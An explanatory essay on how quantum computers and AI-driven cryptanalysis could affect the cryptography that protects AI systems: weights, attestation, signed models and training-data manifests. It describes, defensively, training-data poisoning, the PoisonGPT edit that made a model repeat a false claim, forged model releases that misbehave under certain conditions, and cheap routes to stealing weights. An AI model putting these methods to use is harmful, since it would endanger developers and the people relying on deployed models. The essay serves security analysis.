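# Judging whether a new computing technology threatens AI systems: demonstrated and speculative attack capabilities

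## Encryption, hard problems and new kinds of computer

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and show who produced it. Banks, phones, governments and the companies that build AI systems all depend on it. Most cryptography relies on the assumption that certain calculations take far too long for anyone to finish, and new kinds of computer put that assumption in doubt. Every few years, a laboratory or company announces a machine based on an unfamiliar principle, and some people conclude that it will defeat encryption or, more recently, AI security. Security analysts then have to advise their employers whether to spend money in response.

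Claims that quantum computers threaten encryption usually give an analyst little useful information. The News International's *What is Q-day?* (2026) opens by calling quantum computers "an existential threat to modern encryption" and says Google and IBM plan to have code-breaking machines within four years. Even if this is all correct, an analyst can't use it to set a budget, because "modern encryption" covers several different kinds of encryption, and the same machine would break some and barely affect others.

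The analyst needs a threat model, which states what the defender wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what resources that would take. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) treats threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence for selected data in a system. A hospital has one threat model if it worries about a thief with a stolen laptop, and another if it worries about an intelligence service that copies its network traffic and is willing to wait fifteen years to read it. A quantum computer matters very little in the first case but a great deal in the second, because of how encryption works.

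### Keys, signatures and hashes

In symmetric cryptography, both sides use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES is fast, so most disk and network encryption uses it. The difficulty is getting the key to the other party when someone may be listening.

Public-key cryptography deals with that. Each party has two mathematically related keys, one published and one kept private. Working out the private key from the public one should be infeasible. Most systems today use either RSA (named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) or elliptic curves. Both are much slower than AES, so two computers typically use them only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, which AES then uses to encrypt the rest of the conversation. An attacker who can break that exchange can therefore read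 everything that follows without attacking AES.

The same kind of key pair also produces digital signatures, which software updates rely on. The signer combines the data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the data came from the key's owner and that nobody has altered it since.

Signatures in turn rely on hash functions. A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256) and needs no key. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given value, or two inputs that produce the same one. The second property matters because signers sign a file's hash rather than the whole file. An attacker who had a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and then swap in the other.

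### What "hard" means

Public-key cryptography needs problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes seconds on paper, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes noticeably longer. RSA relies on the same difference, with a product of roughly 600 digits.

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem. In its simplest version, someone multiplies a number by itself a secret number of times, keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, and publishes the result. The attacker has to work out how many multiplications there were. The elliptic-curve version replaces the numbers with points on a curve and the multiplication with a way of adding points.

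Lattice problems came into practical use more recently. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the corners of a slanted grid, but cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. In one typical problem, the attacker is given a location near a lattice point and must find the nearest point. This is easy to do by eye in two dimensions, but the known methods take far too long when there are hundreds.

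BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security, says in *The status of quantum computer development* that public-key cryptography rests on the *assumed* difficulty of factoring and discrete logarithms. Cryptographers assume a problem is hard when many capable people have tried for decades to solve it and failed.

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of breaking a scheme in bits. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a scheme as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. AES with a 128-bit key, the standard example, has 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the best practical attack is more or less to try them all. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to do so, and a billion such machines would need around eleven billion years.

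A draft key-management guide that NIST issued in December 2025 gives the key sizes that provide equal strength against ordinary computers:

| Security level | AES key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | none | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | 192 bits | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
| 256 bits | 256 bits | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

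An analyst can evidently learn very little from key length alone. RSA needs such long keys because mathematicians have found factoring methods that are far better than trial and error. Strength also depends on the weakest part of a system, so a 256-bit AES key sent under AES-128 encryption gives only 128 bits of protection.

### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which are physical objects such as atoms or small superconducting circuits. A group of qubits can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s. The weight on each string, called its amplitude, determines how likely that string is to appear when someone measures the qubits. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* explains that a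 full description of n qubits takes 2^n − 1 complex numbers, or about a thousand trillion for 50 qubits.

A quantum computer can hold every possible answer in superposition, but measuring it yields only one string, at random, and destroys the superposition. Superposition alone is therefore no more likely to find the right answer than guessing.

Quantum algorithms depend on interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel. Shor gives an example with one operation and two possible starting states. From either state alone, the operation gives each of two results half the time. From an equal superposition of the two states with opposite signs, the contributions to one result are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the other result appears every time. A quantum algorithm has to arrange interference on a huge scale so that contributions to wrong answers cancel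 and contributions to right answers reinforce each other. People know how to do this well for only some problems.

Factoring, unfortunately for RSA, is one of them. Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, turns factoring into a question about repetition. Take the number 15 and pick a smaller one, say 7. The successive powers of 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 15, run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the pattern has period 4. Go half a period along, to 7², and the remainder is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (With larger numbers there is one more easy step, a greatest common divisor, and some starting choices fail, in which case one picks another.)

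For a 600-digit number, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find this way. A quantum computer can hold a vast range of exponents in superposition, compute all the corresponding powers together, and then apply the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal the period. The number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, so longer keys slow the attacker only modestly and are a poor defence.

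A closely related algorithm finds discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. The same idea would therefore break nearly all the public-key cryptography in common use. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) lists RSA, Diffie-Hellman key exchange and the elliptic-curve schemes as vulnerable, for both signatures and key exchange.

Symmetric encryption faces a much weaker attack. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, imagines a phone directory of N names in random order. For an even chance of finding a given person, an ordinary computer has to look at half the entries. Grover's algorithm needs on the order of √N steps, so roughly a thousand for a directory of a million names. It begins with equal amplitudes for all entries. Each round flips the sign of the correct entry's amplitude and then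 reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the correct one a little. After about √N rounds a measurement will probably show the right entry. (The number of rounds has to be about right, since the amplitude shrinks again if the machine keeps going.)

Searching for an AES key is much like searching that directory. Grover's algorithm would cut the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to about 2^64, and for a 256-bit key to about 2^128. The 2^64 figure understates the difficulty, because each step is a full AES computation on quantum hardware and the steps have to run one after another. Doubling the key length restores the original margin. A quantum computer would therefore be almost no help to the thief with the stolen laptop, since the disk is encrypted with AES. Moody and colleagues report that NIST does not expect to replace AES or its main hash functions because of quantum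 computers.

Grover also cites a proof that no quantum computer can solve a search problem in substantially fewer than √N steps when the problem has no structure to exploit. The large speedups come from structure, like the repeating powers in Shor's algorithm, and nobody has found anything comparable in AES. According to the subheading of the article in The News International, quantum computers can solve "any problem" more efficiently, but this omits the distinction an analyst most needs, between problems with exploitable structure and those without it.

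### From qubits to a working attack

All of this assumes a machine that runs the algorithm correctly. Real qubits lose their superposition through contact with their surroundings, and every operation on them is slightly inaccurate. Shor warned that both problems get worse as the machine grows. Error correction counters them by spreading the information of one qubit over many. Engineers therefore distinguish a physical qubit, which is one error-prone piece of hardware, from a logical qubit, a reliable unit that usually takes many physical ones to make. An announcement of "a thousand qubits" means very different things depending on which kind the company is counting.

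A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in use. No such machine exists. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, the agency's cryptographer Andrew Regenscheid calls current machines "much too small and unstable" to do this and says nobody knows how far off a capable one is.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and that designers expect to withstand quantum ones. NIST published its first three standards in 2024, after cryptographers around the world had spent seven years attacking the candidates and had found weaknesses in several. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may also make them easier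 to attack. In November 2026 Anthropic released a new quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. But according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, using the algorithm against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already infeasible.

The main reason to replace working cryptography before a quantum computer can break it is an attack known as harvest now, decrypt later. An adversary records and stores encrypted traffic today, including the opening key exchange. Once a capable quantum computer is available, the adversary breaks the exchange, recovers the AES key and decrypts the traffic. This is the hospital's second threat model. Medical records can stay sensitive for decades, so they are exposed from the day somebody copies the traffic.

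Signatures mostly avoid this problem. As Moody and colleagues point out, a login or other identity check is safe as long as the algorithm is secure at the moment of the check, so an attacker in 2040 can't go back and impersonate someone in 2026. One exception is a device whose signature-checking code can't be updated after manufacture. If it is still running when a quantum computer arrives, it will accept forged software, so it needs post-quantum signatures from the start.

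### The other candidates

Quantum computing gets more attention than other exotic hardware for a reason that Shor sets out at the start of his paper. Computer scientists had come to believe that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown, relative to all the resources the device uses. If so, a strange new machine may be usefully faster, but it can't make a hopeless problem easy. Some analog designs seemed to break the rule, until people noticed that they required parts of exponentially fine precision or exponential amounts of energy. Quantum mechanics is the exception that has held up best. People have nonetheless made similar claims for quite a range of technologies:

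- Special-purpose chips do one calculation, such as testing keys, much faster and more cheaply than a general processor.
- Optical computers calculate with light, often performing many operations in parallel.
- DNA computers encode candidate answers in strands of DNA and let chemical reactions sort through enormous numbers of them.
- Quantum annealers are quantum devices that settle towards low-energy states to solve optimisation problems, and they do not run Shor's algorithm.
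- Analog chips represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages.
- Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons fire, mainly to save energy.
- AI systems run on ordinary chips and search for better methods of attack.

Unlike the other technologies in this section, AI needs no new physics. It could find a shortcut through a problem assumed to be hard, and that shortcut may work on computers attackers already own. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026).

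## What an AI system loses if a hard computation becomes easy

An AI company has to protect the same things as any firm that holds customer data, plus a few assets of its own. The most valuable asset is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, a figure cited in a 2024 study of weight security by RAND, a US research institute. Anyone who steals a model's weights pays only for the chips to run it, and can use it without the company's monitoring or rules.

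AI systems mostly rely on a few standard cryptographic tools. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, combines a public-key exchange with AES encryption. It also relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website or company. Stored data usually needs only AES. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the general practice on protected cloud servers as TLS for network traffic and LUKS, a Linux disk-encryption system, for disks.

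Some assets need secrecy, meaning only the intended people can read them. Others need authenticity, meaning they come from the stated source and nobody has altered them.

| Asset | Usual cryptography | What has to hold | For how long | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights in storage | AES, with the keys in a separate key-management system | Secrecy | Until the model is obsolete, perhaps a few years | A copy of the model, free of monitoring and usage limits |
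| Model weights in transit | TLS | Secrecy | The same | The same copy, from recorded traffic |
| Training data | AES in storage, TLS in transit | Secrecy, if the data is private | Decades for personal records | Private records and licensed material |
| Data manifests (lists of training files and their labels) | Often nothing; sometimes hashes and a signature | Authenticity | As long as anyone trains on the data or audits it | Some control over what the model learns |
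| User conversations | TLS in transit, AES in storage | Secrecy | Decades for medical or legal matters | The conversations |
| Signed model files | SHA-256 hashes under a public-key signature | Authenticity | As long as people install the file | An altered model that passes as the developer's |
| Hardware attestation (proof of which machine is running the model) | Signatures that lead back to a key inside the chip | Authenticity | The working life of the chip | A machine under the attacker's control that passes as a secure one |
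| API credentials | Long random strings sent through TLS | Secrecy | Until the owner replaces them | Use of the account and access to its data |
| Identities of AI agents | Signed tokens or certificates | Authenticity | As long as other services trust the signing key | The power to act as any agent that the key vouches for |
| Software and firmware updates | Public-key signature | Authenticity | The working life of the device | The power to run any code on the device |

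Shor's algorithm would undermine the protections in every row that involves TLS or a public-key signature. Weights on an AES-encrypted disk would be safe from it, unless somebody had used RSA to send or store the disk's key.

### How long the secrets have to last

These lifetimes are rough, and the one for weights is the most debatable. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Five more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 180, so matching a $200 million model would cost a little over $1 million even if chips got no cheaper. An intelligence service that recorded encrypted weights in 2026 and decrypted them in 2036 would probably gain little. A model that can help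 someone build a biological weapon is an exception, since it stays dangerous however old it is. Weights are also awkward to record, because they run to terabytes and RAND advises companies never to send them over public channels.

User conversations are much more exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. They are small, they cross the public internet, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A state can intercept such traffic without much difficulty. In *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) report that for an hour in April 2020, the Russian telecoms company Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of internet addresses belonging to Google, Amazon and other US companies, which drew their traffic through Russian equipment. They acknowledge that such incidents can be mistakes, but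 even a mistake would have exposed the traffic.

An API key, the string a program sends to identify its account, travels in the same traffic. An attacker can't use Shor's algorithm on it directly, because it has no matching public key to calculate it from. Anyone who decrypts the recorded connection can read the API key, but a careful owner will have replaced it by then.

### What a forger can do

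A company that replaces its signature scheme before an attack exists loses nothing to forgers. When authenticity does fail, secrecy often fails too. For example, a browser that accepts a fake certificate sets up a properly encrypted connection to the impostor, who can read everything sent over it. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, and produced fake ones. According to RAND, the attack exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. Browsers carry certificate companies' public keys so that they can check certificates. Someone who could calculate a company's private key from its public key could produce fake certificates without a break-in that anyone might notice.

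AI agents that send email or make purchases can identify themselves with certificates or with signed tokens, which state who the agent is and what it may do. An attacker who forged an agent's token could do whatever the owner had authorised the agent to do, which may include spending money. Forged tokens are a familiar problem in cloud computing. RAND notes that the attackers in the SolarWinds breach, a large espionage operation discovered in 2020, forged Microsoft cloud authentication tokens and compromised the affected organisations' cloud resources.

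### Checking the machine that runs the model

Companies often run models on hardware they don't own, and confidential computing is meant to let them do this without trusting the owner. The processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, and the owner never has the keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists weights, prompts and generated text among the protected data. The customer first needs proof that the remote machine has these protections, which attestation is meant to provide.

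Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Each chip leaves the factory with a unique secret key burned into it. At startup, the chip combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report of what it is running. The customer's software then follows a chain of five certificates from the second key back to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It also compares the reported hashes with a signed list of approved values. If everything matches, the customer can start sending work to the chip.

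Every step of the check depends on signatures. An attacker who calculated the private key behind NVIDIA's root certificate could issue certificates for a GPU that doesn't exist. A program imitating that GPU would pass the check and receive the weights and prompts in readable form. The customer's software keeps its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the server's copy, but this wouldn't help, because the fake certificates would lead back to the genuine root. Revocation wouldn't help much either, since the attacker could also forge the revocation server's signed answers.

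NVIDIA (2025) specifies the elliptic curve P-384 and the hash function SHA-384 for attesting its network devices. P-384 is stronger against ordinary computers than the curves most websites use, but its longer keys add little protection against Shor's algorithm. Replacing P-384 may also be expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study of AI chip regulation, cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware when the cryptography built into it becomes obsolete.

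An attacker who already has access to the machine may have easier options. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built these protected environments to withstand attacks by software, such as a compromised operating system. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening up the chip to probe it, and they list many flaws that researchers have found in the Intel and AMD processors the GPU has to work with. When they tested the H100, they found that the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was not. Someone controlling the host could therefore see which operations were under way and perhaps skip, repeat or reorder them.

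### Forged models and poisoned training data

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, developed a standard for signing models, explaining that the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it. To sign a model, the developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and puts one signature on the whole bundle. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. IBM does the same for its Granite models and gives users a command that checks whether the signature came from an IBM address.

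An attacker who could forge signatures could change the weights, compute new hashes, and sign the new manifest as the developer. The attacker would not need to break SHA-256, because the new hashes would match the altered files.

Forging a release could do more damage than decrypting weights. An attacker who decrypts a company's weights gets a copy of the model, which is a serious loss for the company but doesn't change the model its customers use. Forging a release lets the attacker change the model that a hospital or bank is running, perhaps so that it misbehaves only in particular circumstances. The weights of models that anyone can download, such as Granite, aren't secret, so authenticity is the only protection on that row of the table that cryptography can offer.

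Forgery of this kind has already happened with ordinary software. RAND describes two cases that exploited weaknesses in MD5, an older hash function. In 2008, researchers used these weaknesses to create a fake certificate authority. In 2012, it emerged that the attackers behind the espionage malware Flame had used them to forge a certificate with Microsoft's signature, which helped them spread the malware. Flame is probably the closest precedent for what a quantum computer would make possible, because the attackers exploited a mathematical weakness in an algorithm to forge a signature rather than to decrypt data.

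The forger still has to deliver the altered model, either by intercepting a download or by getting into a place where people fetch models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) mentions a hack on Hugging Face, a major public repository. But an attacker who gets that far may not need to forge anything, because a signature protects only the users who check it. Google (2023) argued that signing would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable. In that demonstration, researchers edited an open model to repeat a false claim and, without breaking any cryptography, uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's.

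Training data tends to have even less protection. In a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the usual signing tools cover finished model files but not where the training data came from, and that the common formats for documenting a model's history include no cryptographic way to verify it.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested how little training data an attacker would need to change, using a small neural network that identified vehicles by sound and about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the total, as cars. After training on the altered data, the network mistook an average of 95.7% of trucks for cars over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misidentifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most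 2.7 percentage points.

The attack was harder than the 0.5% figure suggests, because those 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The reported percentages also suggest that Dahme had only about 39 trucks to test on. A larger model with thousands of examples might be harder to mislead. Dahme acknowledges that checking accuracy for each type of vehicle would have exposed the attack. Still, the result shows, at least for one small model, that a developer who checks only overall accuracy can miss tampering with a rare category.

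Dahme's main remedy is a signed manifest. The developer hashes each recording together with its label, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any label changes the final value. The developer signs that value with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, and the training program stops if the data doesn't match the signed value.

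The case for using ML-DSA now is that training records may have to show where a model came from for a decade or more. Dahme warns of a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack, in which an adversary saves signed manifests today and forges altered versions once a quantum computer exists. The comparison with harvested encrypted traffic is a little misleading, because the forger needs only the public key and doesn't particularly need to save anything in advance. Unlike the owner of harvested traffic, the developer can also fix the problem by re-signing the old manifests with ML-DSA before a quantum computer exists. Dahme also suggests publishing the Merkle tree's final value in a log that allows additions but no changes. If enough people keep copies of the log, people can still detect a forged manifest after the signature scheme fails, because its value won't match the published one.

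No signature scheme, however strong, can verify that the labels were correct to begin with. If the contractor who supplies the labels falsifies them, or an intruder in the contractor's systems does, the developer will put a valid signature on poisoned data.

### Protections that don't depend on hard problems

Much of what keeps an AI system secure has nothing to do with hard computations. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, running programmes to detect malicious insiders, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The last of these is a good example. Copying two terabytes through a link that allows one megabyte per second takes 23 days, whatever kind of computer the thief has at home. (RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely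 useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.)

A model's refusal to help with dangerous requests also belongs in this group, because it comes from training and doesn't involve a cryptographic key. Whether new hardware would help someone get around it is a separate question.

A new computer can affect these only indirectly. Access-control systems often use certificates or signed tokens to recognise people. If an attacker can forge an employee's token, the system will give the attacker that employee's access, even though it applies its rules correctly. In an example from RAND, an attacker with an employee's credentials might reset the counter that limits how many questions a customer can ask a model, and then ask enough questions to train an imitation of it.

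An analyst has to trace each protection to what it relies on. A data centre's badge reader, for example, might depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, while the guard at the door does not.

### Cheaper ways to get the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, based on interviews with more than 30 specialists and a search for real cases. They include breaking the encryption or authentication that protects the weights, which RAND calls "very costly and quite rare" and expects only a few capable states to manage. Most of the others are a great deal cheaper:

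- A phishing service that gets around multifactor authentication, the second check after a password, costs $400 a month.
- A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.
- A zero-day, meaning a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.
- A forgotten copy may cost nothing. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token gave wider permissions than anyone intended.

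When RAND wrote, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The cases were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In both, people with legitimate access passed the files on, and nobody broke any encryption.

Insiders are an even bigger problem for what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. An employee who couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights can easily remember a good idea and mention it at a conference. The specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

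One reason not to dismiss the cryptographic route is that publicly known cases are a biased sample, since successful intelligence operations tend to stay secret. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking ciphers. The technique became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, already knew about it.

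Phishing takes fresh effort for each target and may fail. Breaking an encryption scheme takes an enormous investment up front, but RAND estimates that an attacker with that capability could in some circumstances use it 10,000 times a year, limited mainly by the risk of discovery. A quantum computer would probably be less convenient, at least at first, because each key would take up time on a scarce machine. Someone who wants one company's weights would therefore do better to start with its staff. An expensive break makes more sense for an intelligence service that wants to read the traffic of many organisations, or for anyone who can attack a single key that a great many people trust, such as the one behind a chip maker's root certificate.

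RAND's estimate of the cost dates from 2024, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that AI may be lowering that cost. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US agencies as saying that the discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

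## Speedup in theory, at real sizes, and in a whole attack

RAND's judgement that breaking encryption is very costly holds only until somebody finds a cheaper way, and researchers announce faster attacks quite often. By "faster" they may mean any of these:

- An asymptotic speedup means that the work grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. At the sizes people use, there may be no gain at all.
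- A lower concrete cost means that the attack takes fewer operations against the key size people have deployed.
- A faster attack as a whole means that the attacker gets the answer sooner for the same money. This includes the cost of loading data, correcting errors and storing results, and the comparison is with ordinary chips working in parallel.

A speedup in theory can easily disappear at real sizes, and a speedup at real sizes can easily fail to make the whole attack faster. Suppose the old attack on an n-bit key takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^20. The new attack takes fewer steps once n passes about 143, and far fewer for very long keys. But at n = 100 it takes about eight billion times as many steps as the old one.

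Factoring provides a real example. In 2023 the computer scientist Oded Regev published a quantum factoring algorithm whose circuit, for an n-bit number, is smaller than those of the best versions of Shor's algorithm by a factor of roughly √n. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, √n is about 45. But Regev's algorithm has to run about √n times, or 50 times for this key, and the number of qubits it needs grows as n^1.5, as Ekerå, a cryptographer with the Swedish Armed Forces, explains in the 2025 talk *On the quantum threat to cryptography*. Ekerå and a colleague, Joel Gärtner, estimated the resources needed for keys of realistic size. They concluded that a single run might need fewer resources than a run of the existing algorithms if quantum memory adds little overhead, but that the whole calculation would not. A later version needs less memory, but it takes more work than the existing algorithms even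 for a single run.

Even an algorithm that needs fewer operations at a realistic problem size may not help an attacker. For example, Grover's algorithm would probably be useless to an attacker searching for an AES-128 key, even though it cuts the number of steps in the search by a factor of 18 billion billion.

The target also matters. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often practise on versions with fewer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on one of these shortened versions. The improvement reduces the actual work needed for the attack, but nobody uses the shortened cipher to protect anything.

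### Longer keys against Shor and Grover

Shor's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so longer keys are a poor defence against it. Ekerå's talk includes estimates from 2021, made with Craig Gidney of Google, that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 8 hours and breaking a 16,384-bit key would take about 20 days on a machine some 13 times as large. By these estimates, making every key eight times as long would make every connection much slower and add less than three weeks to the attack. Researchers have since reduced the estimated resources needed.

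The running time of Grover's algorithm still grows exponentially with key length, so longer keys work well against it. Adding two bits to an AES key doubles the attacker's work, and AES is only slightly slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one.

### Searching for an AES-128 key

Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)·√N rounds to search N keys. For AES-128, that is (π/4)·2^64, or about 1.4 × 10^19, rounds run one after another. A quantum computer that completed one round every microsecond, which is a very optimistic assumption, would need about 460,000 years.

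An attacker with ordinary computers could shorten the search by buying more of them. A thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the keys and finish a thousand times sooner. Adding quantum computers running Grover's algorithm helps much less. If K machines divide the keys between them, each has 2^128/K keys to search and needs (π/4)·√(2^128/K) rounds, so the attack speeds up by a factor of only √K. To finish in one year instead of 460,000, the attacker needs 460,000 squared, or about 200 billion, quantum computers. Together they would use 460,000 times as much machine time as one machine working alone.

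The cryptography engineer Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, cites a 1997 proof by Christof Zalka that no better way of sharing the work exists. He also uses a more realistic time for each round, because a microsecond is already fast for a single reliable gate (one elementary operation on logical qubits) and every round has to compute AES. The most efficient circuit he found has 232 of the slow gates in sequence and uses 724 logical qubits. At that rate, one machine would need over 100 million years. To finish in ten years, the attacker would need about 140 trillion machines, all running for the whole decade without failing.

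Anyone who could afford this could also buy ordinary chips, so they are the right comparison. If each chip tests a trillion AES keys per second, finding a 128-bit key within a year would take about 5 × 10^18 chips on average, or about 10^16 quantum computers on Valsorda's figures. Neither purchase is realistic. The quantum attack would be cheaper only if a computer with 724 logical qubits cost less than about 500 chips. To find the key within a day, the attacker would need 365 times as many chips and 365 squared times as many quantum computers. The two numbers would then be roughly equal, so the quantum attack would lose almost all of its advantage.

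Headline numbers can make a quantum attack look more practical than it is. Jaques (2024), a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, gives the example of a 2015 estimate that put Grover's attack on AES-128 at 2,953 qubits and about 2^86 gates. Both numbers may seem achievable soon, since the qubit count sounds small and the Bitcoin network computes 2^86 hashes in 36 hours. But the estimate counts logical qubits, not physical ones. Bitcoin miners also compute their hashes in parallel on an enormous number of chips, while a quantum computer would have to do most of its work in sequence. According to one of Jaques's slides, which Valsorda reproduces, a Grover search on AES-128 with the usual form of error correction "will never succeed".

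The essay *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* gives the usual rule of thumb that Grover's algorithm halves the effective length of a symmetric key. The rule is correct as a count of rounds, but it's a poor reason to replace AES-128. Valsorda quotes NIST guidance that Grover's algorithm will quite likely give "little or no advantage" against AES, provided nobody finds a new weakness in the cipher itself. NIST also uses AES-128 as the benchmark for its lowest category of post-quantum security.

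AES-256 is safer still. The search takes 2^64 times as many rounds as for AES-128, and since the speedup grows only with the square root of the number of machines, finishing in a year takes 2^128 times as many machines. Even with the original one-microsecond rounds, that comes to about 7 × 10^49 quantum computers, close to the number of atoms in the Earth (roughly 10^50). Companies that already use AES-256 may as well keep it, but Valsorda argues that switching to it because of quantum computers would waste effort that engineers should spend on replacing public-key cryptography.

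His comparison of the two attacks supports this. He puts the ten-year attack on AES-128 at 2^104.5, counting each logical qubit once for every time step. For Shor's attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, he uses a 2026 estimate of 70 million gates, or about 2^26. The ratio is 2^78.5, which is a little too high because he counts qubits only for the AES attack. Even if the elliptic-curve attack used a thousand logical qubits throughout, the ratio would be about 2^68.

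### When a quadratic speedup pays

Grover's algorithm offers a quadratic speedup against AES, and its close relatives offer quadratic speedups for optimisation, financial simulation and parts of machine learning. Many claims that quantum computers will be useful depend on these speedups. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) calculated how long such a computation has to run before a quantum computer beats a classical one. They worked for Google, which builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

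Suppose a quantum computer solves a problem by running a small routine M times, while an ordinary computer has to run it M² times. Each run takes time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on the ordinary one. The quantum computer finishes first only if M·t_Q is less than M²·t_C, so M has to be greater than t_Q/t_C. At the break-even point, the whole computation takes t_Q²/t_C.

The practical benefit then depends on how slow the quantum computer is, and error correction makes it very slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a Toffoli gate, a basic logical operation on three qubits, would take 170 microseconds on an error-corrected superconducting machine, so a routine of 100 such gates would take 17 milliseconds. They assumed an ordinary processor could do the same work in 33 nanoseconds. At those speeds, the quantum computer would break even after about half a million runs of the routine,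 which would take it 2.4 hours.

That estimate assumes that the ordinary computer has a single processor core. Most of these problems are easy to divide up, and against 3,000 processors the break-even time rises to about a year. The quantum computer would itself probably need thousands of ordinary processors just to run its error correction. A routine of 100 gates is also unrealistically simple. A more realistic case is simulated annealing, an optimisation method, applied to a problem with 512 variables. The break-even time is then 320 days against one core and, by the same formula, would be about 2,600 years against 3,000 cores.

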